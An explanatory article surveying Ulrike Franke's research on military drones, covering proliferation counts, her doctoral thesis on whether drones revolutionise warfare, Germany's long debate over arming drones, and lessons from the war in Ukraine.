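# Ulrike Franke's research on military drones and how they spread

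## 2012 to 2019: Counting who has drones

Ulrike Franke researches European defence and new military technology, and has written about military drones since 2013. A drone, also called an unmanned aerial vehicle or UAV, is an aircraft with no person on board. Most military drones carry cameras or other sensors; armed drones also carry weapons they can release. Franke has studied proliferation, the spread of drones to more states and armed groups. She has also asked whether drones amount to a revolution in military affairs, a change in technology, doctrine and organisation large enough to alter how wars are fought.

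In 2012, Franke began a doctorate at New College, Oxford, on Western armed forces' use of drones. In 2015, before finishing it, she joined the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think-tank, where she later became a senior policy fellow and led the work on technology and European power, according to Panthéon-Sorbonne's *Ulrike Franke*. By November 2026, she was a senior associate fellow at ECFR and the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, a policy affiliate of the AI research centre GovAI, and a teacher at Sciences Po Paris, according to RUSI's *Dr Ulrike Franke*.

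### What she counts as a drone

Franke gave her fullest definition of a drone in an interview, Oxford Research Group's *Drone Proliferation* (2019). A drone is an airborne vehicle that has no human operator aboard and carries a payload, lethal or not. It may fly by remote control, along a pre-programmed path, autonomously, or by some combination of these. It is also "designed to be recoverable". That last condition rules out ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and artillery shells.

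The aircraft is one of four components in what Franke calls a drone system. The second is support equipment, such as the ground control station and the launching and recovery gear. The third is infrastructure, which may include satellites, air bases and relay stations. The fourth is the people who programme or fly the aircraft, operate the payload and analyse what it collects.

Her short history of the technology, on a University of Oxford politics blog, starts well before anything that meets this definition. In 1849 the Austrians attacked Venice with unmanned balloons carrying explosives on time fuses, but the wind blew them back over the Austrian lines. Late in the First World War the US military developed the Kettering Bug, a four-metre biplane with an 80 kg warhead that shed its wings and dropped onto its target. Franke calls the QH-50 DASH of the early 1960s, a small helicopter that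 flew from US Navy ships with two torpedoes, "the first real armed drone" because a pilot could steer it remotely and get it back. The heyday of drones came after the 1982 Lebanon War, in which Israel used them successfully in destroying enemy surface-to-air missiles. That success led other armed forces to invest in drones, while satellite navigation and better cameras were making them more useful.

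The recovery condition separates the DASH from the Bug, but it makes loitering munitions awkward to classify. These weapons, also called kamikaze drones, circle until a target is found and then dive into it. On the blog, Franke called them difficult to classify because they resemble both drones and missiles. Her 2019 definition excludes them, yet in her later work on Ukraine she counts single-use weapons as drones, including purpose-built ones. A hobby drone loaded with explosives meets the recovery condition because its maker designed it to return, even if its user doesn't intend to recover it.

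Technology has since made drones harder to distinguish from missiles. SIPRI's 2025 review, *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, finds that better guidance and propulsion are making one-way attack drones more like short-range missiles. This complicates comparisons of the number of "drone states" across the years, because what is being counted has changed.

### The counts

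In 2013 Franke published a German-language article on whether the spread of drones endangered international security, and another on Germany's plans to buy armed ones. According to the second article's abstract, in the University of Oxford's *Ulrike Franke asks Which drone suits me best?*, three states used armed drones (Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States) and about 70 had unarmed ones. She gave a more exact count of 76 countries "known or suspected" to have military drones as of September 2013. She set out the country figures and her method in "The Global Diffusion of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles (UAVs), or 'Drones'", a chapter in a 2014 Routledge volume on precision strike warfare.

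Several other counts allow a comparison. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think-tank, published one (CNAS 2015). The Center for the Study of the Drone produced a "Drone Databook", whose results appear in AIAA's *Study Shows More Countries Operating Military UAVs* (2019). Agnès Callamard, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, gave figures in June 2020. The German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, quoted them at length in *Der Einsatz von bewaffneten Drohnen weltweit* (2020). The most recent numbers come from the publisher's description of the *De Gruyter Handbook of Drone Warfare*, edited by Rogers (2024).

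| Date | Figure | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | 76 states | Known or suspected to have military drones | Franke, University of Oxford blog |
| June 2015 | 87 states | Known to operate drones; ten had armed drones | CNAS |
| January 2019 | "90+" states | Employ some type of military drone | Franke, in Oxford Research Group |
| September 2019 | 95 of 101 states studied | Active inventory of military drones | AIAA |
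| June 2020 | At least 102 states | Active inventory of military drones; about 40 owned or were acquiring armed drones | Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages |
| 2024 | At least 113 states and 65 non-state actors | "Access to weaponized drone technologies" | Rogers |

Franke's "90+" holds up well against the Databook, which counted 95 states eight months later, after a year's work. The Databook also reported 58% growth over the previous decade, which implies a starting point of about 60 states. That agrees with the handbook's figure of 60 states with a military drone programme in 2010. Franke's count of 76 for 2013 is a plausible intermediate figure.

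The 2024 figure of 113 states probably continues the older series, which covers military drones of any kind, so "weaponized" is probably too strong. Otherwise, the number of states with armed drones would have nearly tripled in four years. The figure for armed groups also suggests that the word is too strong. DIIS's *Non-state armed groups in the sky* (2024), a Danish policy brief on civilian-grade drones, also counts just over 65 non-state actors, but says only that they "possess" drones.

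No count of this kind can be exact. The Bundestag's researchers warn that methods differ between datasets and that some governments understate their capabilities while others exaggerate them. Micah Zenko and Sarah Kreps had noted a similar problem with armed drones in *Limiting Armed Drone Proliferation* (2014), writing that the United States concealed some programmes and Iran boasted of aircraft it had not demonstrably tested. A count of owners also gives a state with a few hand-launched aircraft the same weight as the United States. Callamard's report is more informative here because it separates out the largest class of drone, which can fly more than 1,000 km and stay up for over 20 hours. She put the number of states with such aircraft at 35.

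### Why drones spread, and who sells them

Franke's explanation begins with endurance. Many types of drone can stay in the air for 24 hours or more and watch one target throughout, which a crewed aircraft cannot do. Small drones can provide a view inside a building, or reconnaissance for a unit too junior to call on an aircraft. Drones are on average cheaper than crewed alternatives. They also keep soldiers out of harm's way, which matters for political as well as humane reasons, since a government that deploys no troops may find it easier to win support for an operation or to begin one out of public view.

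Zenko and Kreps give much the same list for armed drones. They say a typical medium-altitude drone can stay over a target for up to fourteen hours, compared with four to six for a crewed aircraft. But they draw a darker conclusion, that governments will use force more readily if it looks cheap and safe.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Michael Horowitz, who built the first systematic dataset on the spread of drones for *Droning On* (2017), found that states facing territorial disputes or terrorism were more likely to seek drones, but that threats alone did not explain the pattern. Supply also matters, and Franke stressed two developments. China was more willing than other producers to export armed drones, which about a dozen countries were using by January 2019. The civilian market had also grown rapidly, with hobbyists buying millions of drones. She expected all sides in future conflicts to have drones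 and so to see more of the battlefield, which would make stealth and defences against drones more important.

She also thought commentators exaggerated America's early dominance. Israel, more than the United States, saw the potential of drones in the 1980s. In 2019 she named the United States, Israel and China as the leaders in sophisticated armed systems. Lukas Fiala gives a similar account of China's role in *China's Drone Diplomacy*, where he writes that China became a "supplier of last resort" for militaries in Asia, the Middle East and Africa.

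Turkey, the exporter whose rise has changed the drone trade most, is missing from her 2019 list. A 2026 report by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, puts Turkish defence and aerospace exports at around $10 billion in 2025, including about $2.2 billion in drone systems from the manufacturer Baykar. By then, Franke's attention had moved from finished aircraft to what goes into them. *Drones in Ukraine*, her 2025 article for ECFR, includes overreliance on China among its lessons.

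Franke underestimated how many drones Iran could supply. Commenting on a planned sale to Russia, she made the prediction that became the title of ECFR's *Iran will certainly not be able to deliver hundreds of these systems*. Russia was launching Iranian Shahed drones at Ukraine in large numbers before the end of 2022. These were single-use weapons, which her 2019 definition would have excluded and which can be produced faster than aircraft built to return.

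### Armed groups

Before drones, non-state actors, meaning armed groups that are not governments, almost never had access to the air. Franke told Linda Schlegel in a 2018 interview, *Rising drone capabilities of non-state actors*, that the importance of this change "can hardly be overstated". A group with a drone can see the battlefield from above, gather intelligence and move goods across a border or into a prison. It can also threaten soldiers who are used to controlling the sky where they fight.

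She distinguished three ways that groups get drones. They buy commercial models, build their own with varying skill, or receive military models from a friendly state. Hezbollah, the Lebanese group that Iran backs, had been flying Iranian drones over Israel for more than a decade. But as of 2018, no state had given any group a large armed drone comparable to the American Predator.

Franke observed that groups such as Islamic State used commercial drones first to film propaganda, then for reconnaissance, and finally to carry explosives in combat. She concluded from internal documents, which a Harvard researcher found in 2017, that Islamic State's programme was planned rather than improvised. According to Callamard's report, the programme reached a scale at which Iraqi, Kurdish, American and French forces faced at least 82 drones within 24 hours during the battle for Mosul in 2017.

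Later data show why it is important to distinguish between sources of supply. Eurasia Review's *Off The Shelf* describes a dataset in which only Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis in Yemen, all sponsored by Iran, had military-grade drones. Including commercial drones raised the number of groups to 40, active on every continent except Antarctica. In an April policy brief for the Egmont Institute in Brussels, Goxho (2026) wrote that cheap drones had ended the Western advantage in fighting from a distance.

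### "When, not if"

Schlegel also asked how likely a terrorist attack involving a drone was in the West. "Very likely," Franke replied. "It is a question of when, not if." She considered an attack on an airliner and the assassination of a senior politician the gravest possibilities, but thought it more probable that a drone would carry the kind of bomb otherwise carried in a backpack. Such an attack would not necessarily do more damage than a backpack bomb, but it would spread more fear because the threat would come from the air.

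Within months, on 4 August 2018, two drones carrying explosives reportedly attacked the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas in an apparent assassination attempt. Franke acknowledged uncertainties about the event but thought it had drawn wide attention for the first time to the danger drones pose outside war zones.

The closest match in Europe came eight years later, at Leipzig/Halle airport in Germany. In early August 2026, a small drone armed with the explosive Semtex struck a parked Ukrainian Antonov aircraft but failed to explode, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Drone Defense and Deterrence Questions in Germany* (2026). A second drone collided with a cargo aircraft, which had to make an emergency landing. Federal prosecutors took over the case on 6 August on suspicion of an attempted explosion and dangerous interference with air traffic, according to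 *Bundesanwaltschaft zieht Ermittlungen an sich* (2026).

On 1 September the German government blamed Russia for the attack and described it as part of a long campaign to destabilise Europe, according to RFE/RL's *Germany Says Russia Behind 'Hybrid Attack' At Leipzig Airport*. This was the government's judgement, not a court's. Investigators were still working on 12 September, when Euronews' *Drone attack on Leipzig* (2026) reported leads to two suspects, one reportedly linked to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Russia denies any part in sabotage in Europe. Vladimir Putin responded to the German accusation by asking where the evidence was, according to *Німеччина назвала Росію відповідальною за невдалу атаку дронів у Лейпцигу* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site h.ua.

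Franke's forecast of "when, not if" had no deadline, so a year without an attack could not have refuted it, but its content is easier to test. She was right about the method, explosives on a small drone, and about aviation as a target, although the aircraft at Leipzig was a parked freighter rather than an airliner full of passengers. But she was describing terrorists and other armed groups. If the German government is right, the attacker was a state using a type of weapon she associated with groups too weak to have an air force.

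### The case that the alarm was exaggerated

The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli doubted that a growing list of owners meant much. In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare*, they argued that drone warfare requires an industry able to build advanced aircraft, as well as the infrastructure and organisation to use them. They examined loitering munitions, surveillance drones and autonomous combat aircraft, and found that even the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt them. They concluded that fears about the diffusion of drone warfare were "significantly exaggerated".

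They went further in a shorter piece for The Diplomat, *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016). They argued that even if more than 80 countries had advanced drones and everything needed to run them, which was not the case, rifle fire and off-the-shelf software could still defeat the drones. They concluded that the spread of drones was unlikely to have any lasting effect on international stability.

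Much of this is consistent with Franke's own account. Only one of her four components is the aircraft, and the other three are largely what the Gillis say most states lack. She also warned against generalising about drones, which range from the Black Hornet, a helicopter 12 cm across, to the Global Hawk, with a 40-metre wingspan. When she said that drones "are not like nuclear weapons", she meant that building *some* type of drone takes little sophistication. Her figures of 76 and "90+" count states with some type of drone, so they don't show how many could run a campaign with Predators.

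Michael Kreuzer's later assessment, *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare – A Ten Year Review*, fits this division. Advanced strategic drones spread only to a limited extent, while simpler tactical ones came into wide use. Chinese and Turkish exports have loosened the industrial constraint, since a state can now buy drones it cannot build, but the organisational constraint is harder to overcome through purchases.

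The distinction does not settle whether simple drones matter. The Gillis thought they were too easy to stop. Franke agreed in 2018 that drones were comparatively easy to shoot down, but she thought it was difficult to detect them and to shoot them down at a bearable cost. Later events fit her view better. The Gillis had also counted loitering munitions among the weapons that rich countries struggle to field, and the war in Ukraine has weakened this part of their case most.

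## 2013 to 2021: The doctoral thesis and Germany's argument over armed drones

In her doctoral thesis, *The unmanned revolution* (2018), Franke studied what armed forces do with drones once they have them, which a list of owners does not show. She asked whether drones are revolutionary. She wrote that many people already thought so because drones were spreading fast, reminded them of science fiction and operated in secrecy.

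### The thesis and its framework

Franke based her framework on the idea of a revolution in military affairs, which requires more than a new technology. *Drones and the Future of Air Warfare*, as quoted in From Balloons to Drones' *#BookReview*, distinguishes such a revolution from a technological one, whose effects spread across all of society. Drones could therefore transform filming and parcel delivery without changing war much.

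She looked for five types of change, which roughly concern how forces carry out missions (operational), the principles they teach (doctrinal), the purposes for which states use force (strategic), how the services structure themselves (organisational), and what happens to the people who fight and the society behind them (social and societal). She applied the framework to the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, and asked what effect the word "revolutionary" had on each country's use of drones.

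Her first main finding was that the most fundamental change drones had made was a social one, to how combatants experience war. She called this change "possibly revolutionary", which is more cautious than her subtitle, *How drones are revolutionising warfare*.

Franke's other main finding was that talk of an "Unmanned Revolution" had a strong influence in Germany but less in the United States and Britain, where it was less common. She had expected such talk to encourage armed forces to buy drones and rethink their doctrine early, since they would want to prepare for the revolution. In Germany, the intense debate about drones held back both.

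The three countries also differed in the drones they flew. The figures below come from Franke's chapter in Aaronson and Johnson's RUSI report *Hitting the Target?* (2013) and from *Zur aktuellen Drohnendebatte* (2020), which she wrote with Sophie Scheidt of the German Institute for Defence and Strategic Studies.

| | United States | United Kingdom | Germany | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large long-endurance drones, early 2013 | Fewer than 500 | Five, with five more planned | Three | Aaronson and Johnson |
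| Smaller tactical drones, early 2013 | About 10,000 | Over 100, with 160 tiny Black Hornets on order | Hundreds | Aaronson and Johnson |
| Armed drones in use, 2020 | Yes | Yes | No | Franke and Scheidt |
| Able to fly large drones from home, 2020 | Yes | Yes, mostly through American infrastructure | No | Franke and Scheidt |
| Effect of the "revolution" label | Limited | Limited | Held back procurement and doctrine | Franke |

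### How combatants experience war

Franke and Scheidt write that the crews of armed drones are in a historically new situation because they are relatively safe but psychologically more involved in the fighting than many soldiers in the country where it takes place. They quote a German air force pilot who had flown both drones and Tornado jets. After following a man with a drone for ten minutes, he said, you get a feeling for him and see that he has a wife and children. In a Tornado, he had three seconds to identify the target before dropping the bomb.

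Early American studies found high stress among drone pilots, and possibly higher rates of post-traumatic stress disorder than among pilots of crewed aircraft. In *Drohnenkrieg*, a 2021 article in *Internationale Politik* on common claims about drone war, Franke warned against generalising from these studies. The American pilots were under unusual pressure because the US Air Force was short of drone pilots, and they worked from the United States rather than the country of deployment.

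In *Drone Pilots*, Rauch and Ansari reached a similar conclusion to her thesis in a different way. They studied US Air Force drone personnel, partly through their diaries, and concluded that the technology had revolutionised warfare, in part by creating a kind of intimacy at a distance.

Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer disagrees about the novelty. In *Not so remote drone warfare* (2021), he calls it a myth that remoteness is new, and another that drone crews really differ from the pilots of crewed aircraft. He and Franke both reject the idea that distance makes crews indifferent. He is right that distance is old, since artillery can hit a target 40 km away, as Franke and Scheidt point out. But it is harder to find earlier wars in which attackers could watch one person for hours from safety and then watch the aftermath of the strike.

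Few soldiers have had that experience. In her 2013 chapter, Franke stresses that people nearby control most drones. Her finding would apply much more widely if it also covered infantry who use small drones or patrol with one overhead.

### German drones in Afghanistan

In a conference paper, *A Revolution in Warfare?*, Franke asked whether unarmed drones, used only at the tactical level, could still influence strategy and political decisions. She chose to study the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces, because people who said that drones were revolutionising war usually had American targeted killings in mind. She interviewed Bundeswehr personnel and political officials.

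The Bundeswehr acquired its first surveillance drone in 1972 but had hardly any when it went to Afghanistan in 2002. Franke calls LUNA, a 40 kg aircraft launched there in 2003, the force's "unmanned workhorse" in Berlin Policy Journal's *Red Herring & Black Swan*. It had flown more than 6,000 sorties by 2014. The army added the small ALADIN in 2005, the KZO in 2009 and the MIKADO multicopter in 2011. The KZO proved expensive and awkward to handle. In 2010 the air force began leasing a larger Israeli drone, the Heron 1. All five carried only cameras and other sensors.

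Her published accounts offer evidence on each of the five types of change, and the operational change is the clearest. German forces used drones to find roadside bombs, roadblocks and traffic jams, and could see over courtyard walls with MIKADO. For most of the mission, drones were the only German aircraft available for surveillance, and in its later years no German patrol left camp without a Heron 1 overhead.

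The organisational change was more modest. The army ran four systems and the air force one, and the Bundeswehr had bought almost all of them specifically for Afghanistan. Doctrine lagged behind, and Franke found that even doctrinal documents contained little about which conflicts the Bundeswehr expected and where drones fitted in. Socially, the German case was very different from the American one. The crews worked inside Afghanistan, some beside the troops they were helping and some from a camp at Mazar-e-Sharif.

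The drone was a tactical tool, but it had an indirect strategic effect because its limits influenced national politics. When insurgents attacked a patrol, the drone's crew could watch and pass on information, but could not intervene. In her 2021 article, Franke traces the Bundeswehr's wish for armed drones to such missions. Allies' experience added to it, and armed American drones had helped German soldiers at least twice. In 2012 the defence minister, Thomas de Maizière, backed buying armed drones, and the argument that followed continued under several governments.

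### What the media got wrong

Franke's first contribution to the debate was a 2013 chapter for which she screened the media of major European countries. She identified five misconceptions about drones: that most are large aircraft flown from far away, that most are armed, that states use them mainly for targeted killings, that only the United States, Israel and a few European countries have them, and that they have only military uses.

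Her examples show how the errors arose. *Die Zeit*, a German weekly, compared Germany's planned Euro Hawk to Big Bertha, a giant First World War howitzer, and discussed whether Germany might use the drone to kill terrorists. The Euro Hawk was an unarmed surveillance aircraft. *The Daily Telegraph* illustrated an article on civilian drones in America with a picture of a Predator, although the holders of drone permits included universities that were unlikely to be able to operate one.

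Franke countered this picture with numbers. The CIA had 30 to 35 drones, less than 1% of the tens of thousands in the world. She estimated that there were at most about a thousand drones of the Predator's class.

These figures correct the public's idea of a typical drone, but they are a poor guide to which drones deserve attention. People who knew only about the CIA's small fleet still knew about the drones that raised the hardest legal questions. By 2020, American targeted killings in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia had left between 4,732 and 6,825 people dead, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which Franke and Scheidt cite.

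Her complaint is stronger when applied to Germany, where the debate was supposed to be about the country's own purchases. She counted 102 mentions of drones in the Bundestag, the German parliament, between 2006 and 2014, and almost half concerned American drones. When members finally questioned the government about its plans for an armed drone, on 31 January 2013, they spent most of the time on Pakistan. One liberal member asked what this had to do with German procurement, "for God's sake". The press also began calling drones "killer robots", a term it had previously used only for the *Terminator* films.

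### Civilian deaths

Franke wrote that reports of American strikes on wedding parties had rightly caused horror. But she found no reliable data showing that drones kill more civilians than crewed aircraft do. She and Scheidt identified four possible causes of civilian deaths: technical failure, bad information, unexpected events, and a decision to accept civilian deaths for a military purpose.

They see no general disadvantage for drones in the first three. Drones often carry the same sensors as crewed aircraft and can watch for longer, which provides better information. They also carry both camera and weapon, which leaves less time for something unexpected to happen between identifying a target and striking it. The fourth is policy. British drone operations in Afghanistan, which were under orders to accept no civilian deaths, killed fewer civilians per mission than American ones in Pakistan.

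The comparison is suggestive, but the two campaigns differed in many ways besides their orders. Franke reports that civilian casualties from American strikes in Afghanistan fell after a policy change under President Obama, which is a better comparison because the country and the air force stayed the same. She concludes that drones *can* reduce civilian deaths if the information is good and the rules are strict, but that nothing about the technology guarantees it. There is too little data for critics to prove their case or for her to show that drones are generally safer.

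### A lower threshold for killing

Critics feared that drones would make it too easy for governments to choose force and for crews to kill. Bayer and Meißner (2020), in *Bewaffnete Drohnen*, quote a parliamentary motion in which the Left party combined the two fears, arguing that politicians and commanders become readier to use lethal force because soldiers no longer face any risk.

In 2021, Franke's answer to whether drones made it easier for governments to intervene was "perhaps". Drones cannot conquer territory, so they can replace only some operations. She also took up an argument from Zack Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu that if drones did make intervention easier, this would apply to humanitarian missions too. She and Scheidt cited a study by Michael Horowitz, Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann, which found that drones could make counter-terrorism operations more likely but had no clear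 effect on the likelihood of war between states.

On Germany, she replied more specifically that every Bundeswehr deployment needs a mandate from the Bundestag, and that the law goes by where the weapon strikes, regardless of where the pilot sits. She thought it unlikely, though not impossible, that a handful of drones would make a cautious parliament warlike.

Bayer and Meißner, who shared Franke's support for armed drones, were too quick to dismiss the fear as one about possibilities rather than realities. E-International Relations' *Human Judgment in Remote Warfare* describes a common concern that remote weapons have already let the United States use force outside active war zones with little political resistance. In a YouGov poll of 1,966 British adults in February 2013, 47% agreed that drones made it too easy for Western governments to strike abroad. Franke's reply is better because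 it rests on German institutions, but it will persuade only those who trust them. She and Scheidt acknowledged this when they wrote that the objection was more about trust in politics than about drones.

Franke and Scheidt found no solid evidence for the worry about a "PlayStation mentality" among drone crews. They noted that British crews in Afghanistan fired on only 7% of their flights, although this figure means little without one for crewed aircraft on similar missions. Franke admitted that the anecdotes conflict and that some American pilots described such a mentality.

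Sharief (2020) reached the opposite conclusion in a doctoral thesis in law, arguing that physical and psychological distance makes the enemy anonymous and partly dehumanises him, which lowers resistance to killing. American studies found stress among drone crews, which fits poorly with this account but does not refute it, since a person may kill more readily and still suffer for it afterwards. Franke and Scheidt took the risk seriously enough to recommend that German crews work from the country of deployment or a neighbouring one, where they would stay close to their comrades and to the realities of the mission.

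### Autonomy and an arms race

Many German critics treated armed drones as a first step to autonomous war. Franke replied that this would be true only if Germany later bought autonomous weapons. She and Scheidt defined autonomy as the ability to complete a whole decision cycle, from finding and following a target to attacking it and checking the result, without human intervention. The Heron TP, the larger Israeli drone that Germany planned to arm, did not meet that definition because a crew flew it and a person decided whether to fire.

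This answers the objection to the Heron TP, but not to drones in general. In the same 2021 article, Franke acknowledged a trend towards more autonomy in weapons. She also noted that loitering munitions had been hard to stop in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh partly because of their comparatively high autonomy. Germany had once tried to build such weapons. It gave up one project, an anti-radar drone, at the end of the Cold War, and an Israeli company took it over and developed it into the successful and controversial Harpy.

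She also rejected the claim that a German purchase would fuel an arms race. More than 20 states had armed drones by 2021, but few had bought them because an enemy had done so. She did not believe that German restraint set an example either, since many countries, including European partners, had bought drones while Germany was still debating.

### Ten years to a decision

In their 2013 coalition agreement, the governing parties promised to review the legal and ethical questions carefully before any purchase. Parliament's defence committee held an expert hearing in 2014, and in June 2017 the Social Democrats (SPD) withheld the consent they had been expected to give. The next coalition agreed in 2018 to lease the Heron TP, but postponed a separate decision on arming it until after further legal and ethical review. Public discussions and another hearing followed in 2020, after which the SPD again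 refused. Its leader, Norbert Walter-Borjans, said there had not been enough debate.

Franke found the demand for more debate hard to take seriously after more than eight years and hundreds of parliamentary questions. She asked whether any amount would ever be enough, or whether the party was stalling. The party had given the same reason four years earlier, which supports her suspicion.

But Franke's own work partly supports Walter-Borjans. She had complained for years that Germans were discussing the wrong drones. In 2020 she and Scheidt wrote that the country had perhaps still not discussed some questions enough, including how to weigh conflicting values, such as the state's duty to protect the soldiers it sends abroad and the idea that killing in war is legitimate because both sides face danger.

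In 2022, Germany decided to arm the Heron TP. The advocacy network ELNET (2026) sees the drone's procurement and the decision to arm it as a symbol of Germany's gradual move away from strategic restraint. In a list of the Bundeswehr's uncrewed systems, Behörden Spiegel (2025) still described the Heron TP as "weapons-capable" and the Eurodrone, a larger European aircraft, as a future system.

The delay fits the thesis's claim that debate held back procurement, at least for armed drones, but debate cannot explain all of Germany's difficulties. According to Franke herself, earlier German drone projects had failed because of budget cuts and unrealistic technical expectations, and the Euro Hawk collapsed in 2013 after costing about half a billion euros. In September 2026, four years after the decision on the Heron TP, Euronews' *Rethinking drone warfare* (2026) reported that the Bundeswehr was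 rearming but was still behind in procurement, training and adaptation.

Germany has turned much of its attention to small drones and how to stop them. The Bundeswehr has bought German-made interceptor drones that catch other drones in nets, according to the broadcaster DW. Franke told DW that nets should be one layer of a defence that also includes electronic countermeasures and weapons that shoot drones down.

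## 2022 to 2026: What the war in Ukraine changed

Neither side had many drones when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, according to *War of the Drones* (Lofthouse, 2025), a report on a lecture Franke gave at All Souls College, Oxford. By August 2023, the war had involved more drones than any earlier war. In ECFR's *Drones in Ukraine and beyond*, Franke called this a "step change" but rejected the label "the first drone war", because armed forces had already used drones in Vietnam, Kosovo, Afghanistan, Iraq and Nagorno-Karabakh.

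Franke found the number of civilian drones most remarkable. Many of Ukraine's drones, possibly most, began as products for hobbyists or businesses, notably Mavic quadcopters from the Chinese company DJI. She had expected the defence industry to replace them after a first wave, but by March 2024 it had not.

She said so in evidence to the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee, published in its *Implications of the war in Ukraine for UK defence* (2024). She also said that she had argued for years against calling drones revolutionary, but was "starting to change my mind on this a little". Her description of her earlier position fairly reflects her thesis, though not its subtitle. In the Oxford lecture, she said the real revolution was less the drones than how quickly a country's industry can change what it makes.

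### How many drones

In 2023 Franke cited a RUSI estimate that Ukraine was losing 10,000 drones a month. RUSI also estimated that quadcopters lasted an average of three flights in combat and fixed-wing drones six, according to The Washington Post's *The Ukraine war is revolutionizing military technology. Whoever masters it wins* (2023).

Her 2025 article for ECFR follows Ukraine's drone plans through 2024. Early that year the goal was one million drones by the end of the year, and in March the government raised it to two million. In October President Volodymyr Zelensky said the country could make four million a year. Russia was reportedly keeping pace.

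None of these figures is a count of drones built. *Drohnenkriegsführung im Ukrainekrieg* (Capaul 2025) cites Ukraine's defence ministry as saying that about 1.3 million small drones were made and delivered to the armed forces in 2024. Ukraine therefore passed its first goal but probably missed the second.

Drone output reached the stated capacity in 2025. Van Vynckt's *Europe cannot rearm without Ukraine* puts output at four million drones. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army study that draws on 38 interviews, gives 4.5 million for first-person-view (FPV) drones alone. These are small, cheap drones that a pilot steers using live video from the drone's camera, often into a target.

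| Year | Goal or stated capacity | Reported output | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | | 2,000 to 5,000 | Van Vynckt; Molloy |
| 2024 | Goal of 1 million, then 2 million; capacity of 4 million a year | About 1.3 million small drones | ECFR; Capaul |
| 2025 | | 4 million, or 4.5 million FPV drones | Van Vynckt; Molloy |
| 2026 | More than 7 million planned | | Van Vynckt |

Molloy also mentions a potential 20 million a year. That is hard to reconcile with her statement that Ukraine had the capacity to double its output in 2026, which would make about nine million.

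Franke told the Lords in March 2024 that the war was consuming hundreds of thousands of small drones every month. That figure was probably too high at the time, since deliveries to Ukraine of 1.3 million a year come to about 108,000 a month. It was right by 2025, as Molloy gives an average of more than 200,000 a month for Ukrainian forces alone.

Most of these drones miss or never arrive. Franke said in Oxford that for every online clip of a successful strike there might be a dozen to fifty failures. But Ukraine was using drones on a far larger scale than anything in Western Europe. She told the committee that Ukraine was using 60 to 80 types of drone, compared with five to ten in a typical European military, and she could think of only one German type with more than 100 aircraft.

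### Why an advantage doesn't last

Franke's central argument is that a new drone, or a change to an old one, gives one side an advantage for only "days, at most weeks". The enemy learns to shoot it down or to jam it by blocking the radio or satellite signals it depends on. Often the enemy also captures one and copies it. The maker then has to modify the drone or accept that it is largely useless.

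A drone bought today and stored for a future war will probably meet defences designed to beat it, so armed forces gain little from a large stock of finished drones. They need factories that can change a design quickly and produce it in large numbers. Franke recommends modular drones, whose parts a manufacturer can swap as conditions change.

The radio links on FPV drones show how the cycle works. Molloy writes that most of them used two frequency bands in 2023. They also sent analogue video, so an enemy with a receiver on the right frequency could see what the pilot saw and work out the target. Makers moved to digital links that hop between frequencies, and spread them across a much wider range. Jammers then had to cover the whole range, which they still fail to do along much of the front.

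A case from 2026 fits Franke's timescale. In January, Russia began fitting terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to its drones at scale, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. This let pilots steer FPV drones much farther behind the front and threaten Ukrainian supply lines. *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by former Ukrainian defence minister Zagorodnyuk (2026), reports that Ukraine restricted Russia's use of the service in February.

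Fibre-optic drones are an exception to the claim that a technical advantage lasts "at most weeks". They unspool a thin cable as they fly, which leaves no radio link to jam. They appeared in 2024, and *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) still describes them as a reason jamming is losing its value and defenders are returning to physical interception. "At most weeks" fits a new frequency or terminal, but a drone that works on a different principle can keep its advantage for much longer.

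Franke's best-known example is the Bayraktar TB2, a large Turkish drone that fires missiles and returns to base. In early 2022 it was so important in fighting the Russian advance, including the column heading for Kyiv, that it inspired a popular song. By 2024 the drone no longer mattered, largely because of air defences.

The TB2 shows how quickly a vital weapon can lose its value, but it is a weaker example of fast innovation, because Russia did not need a new invention to beat it. James Black of the research institute RAND Europe, who gave evidence alongside Franke, said the TB2 had made a difference for only the first week or two. Then Russia deployed its air defences and electronic warfare systems, and the drone was too vulnerable to them.

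In her other example, a hypothetical one, Franke wrote in 2025 that if European countries had bought 100,000 quadcopters in 2023, the drones would very likely be largely useless by then. Such a purchase had seemed sensible at the time. The invasion had set off a rush for drones across Europe, as O'Callaghan (2023) reported, and the Eastern Europe Studies Centre's *Technological change in the war in Ukraine* advised Europeans to consider buying more expendable systems.

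Franke is probably right that 100,000 quadcopters kept in a warehouse would become obsolete. But if Europe had sent them to Ukraine, they would have lasted ten months at the 2023 rate of loss, and most would not have become obsolete in that time. Old drones can also remain somewhat useful. One of Molloy's interviewees said that new antennas and signal boosters let a standard Mavic fly 15 km out instead of 3 km. The electronics age faster than the airframe, which supports Franke's case for exchangeable parts.

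### What it costs to stop a drone

Most drones are easy targets. Franke wrote in 2023 that the difficulty is having the right defence in the right place at the right time without spending much more than the drone is worth. Black gave the Lords the extreme example of a $1 million missile fired at a $100 drone. In September 2025, nineteen Russian drones entered Polish airspace, and Zagorodnyuk writes that intercepting them cost far more than the drones did.

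Comparing prices alone can mislead, since an expensive missile may be worth firing at a cheap drone that is heading for a power station. In Bluesky posts in November 2025, Franke pointed out that the costs and benefits of drone defence are both hard to calculate. She also warned that a "drone wall", a proposed European network of drone defences, could not solve all of Europe's security problems.

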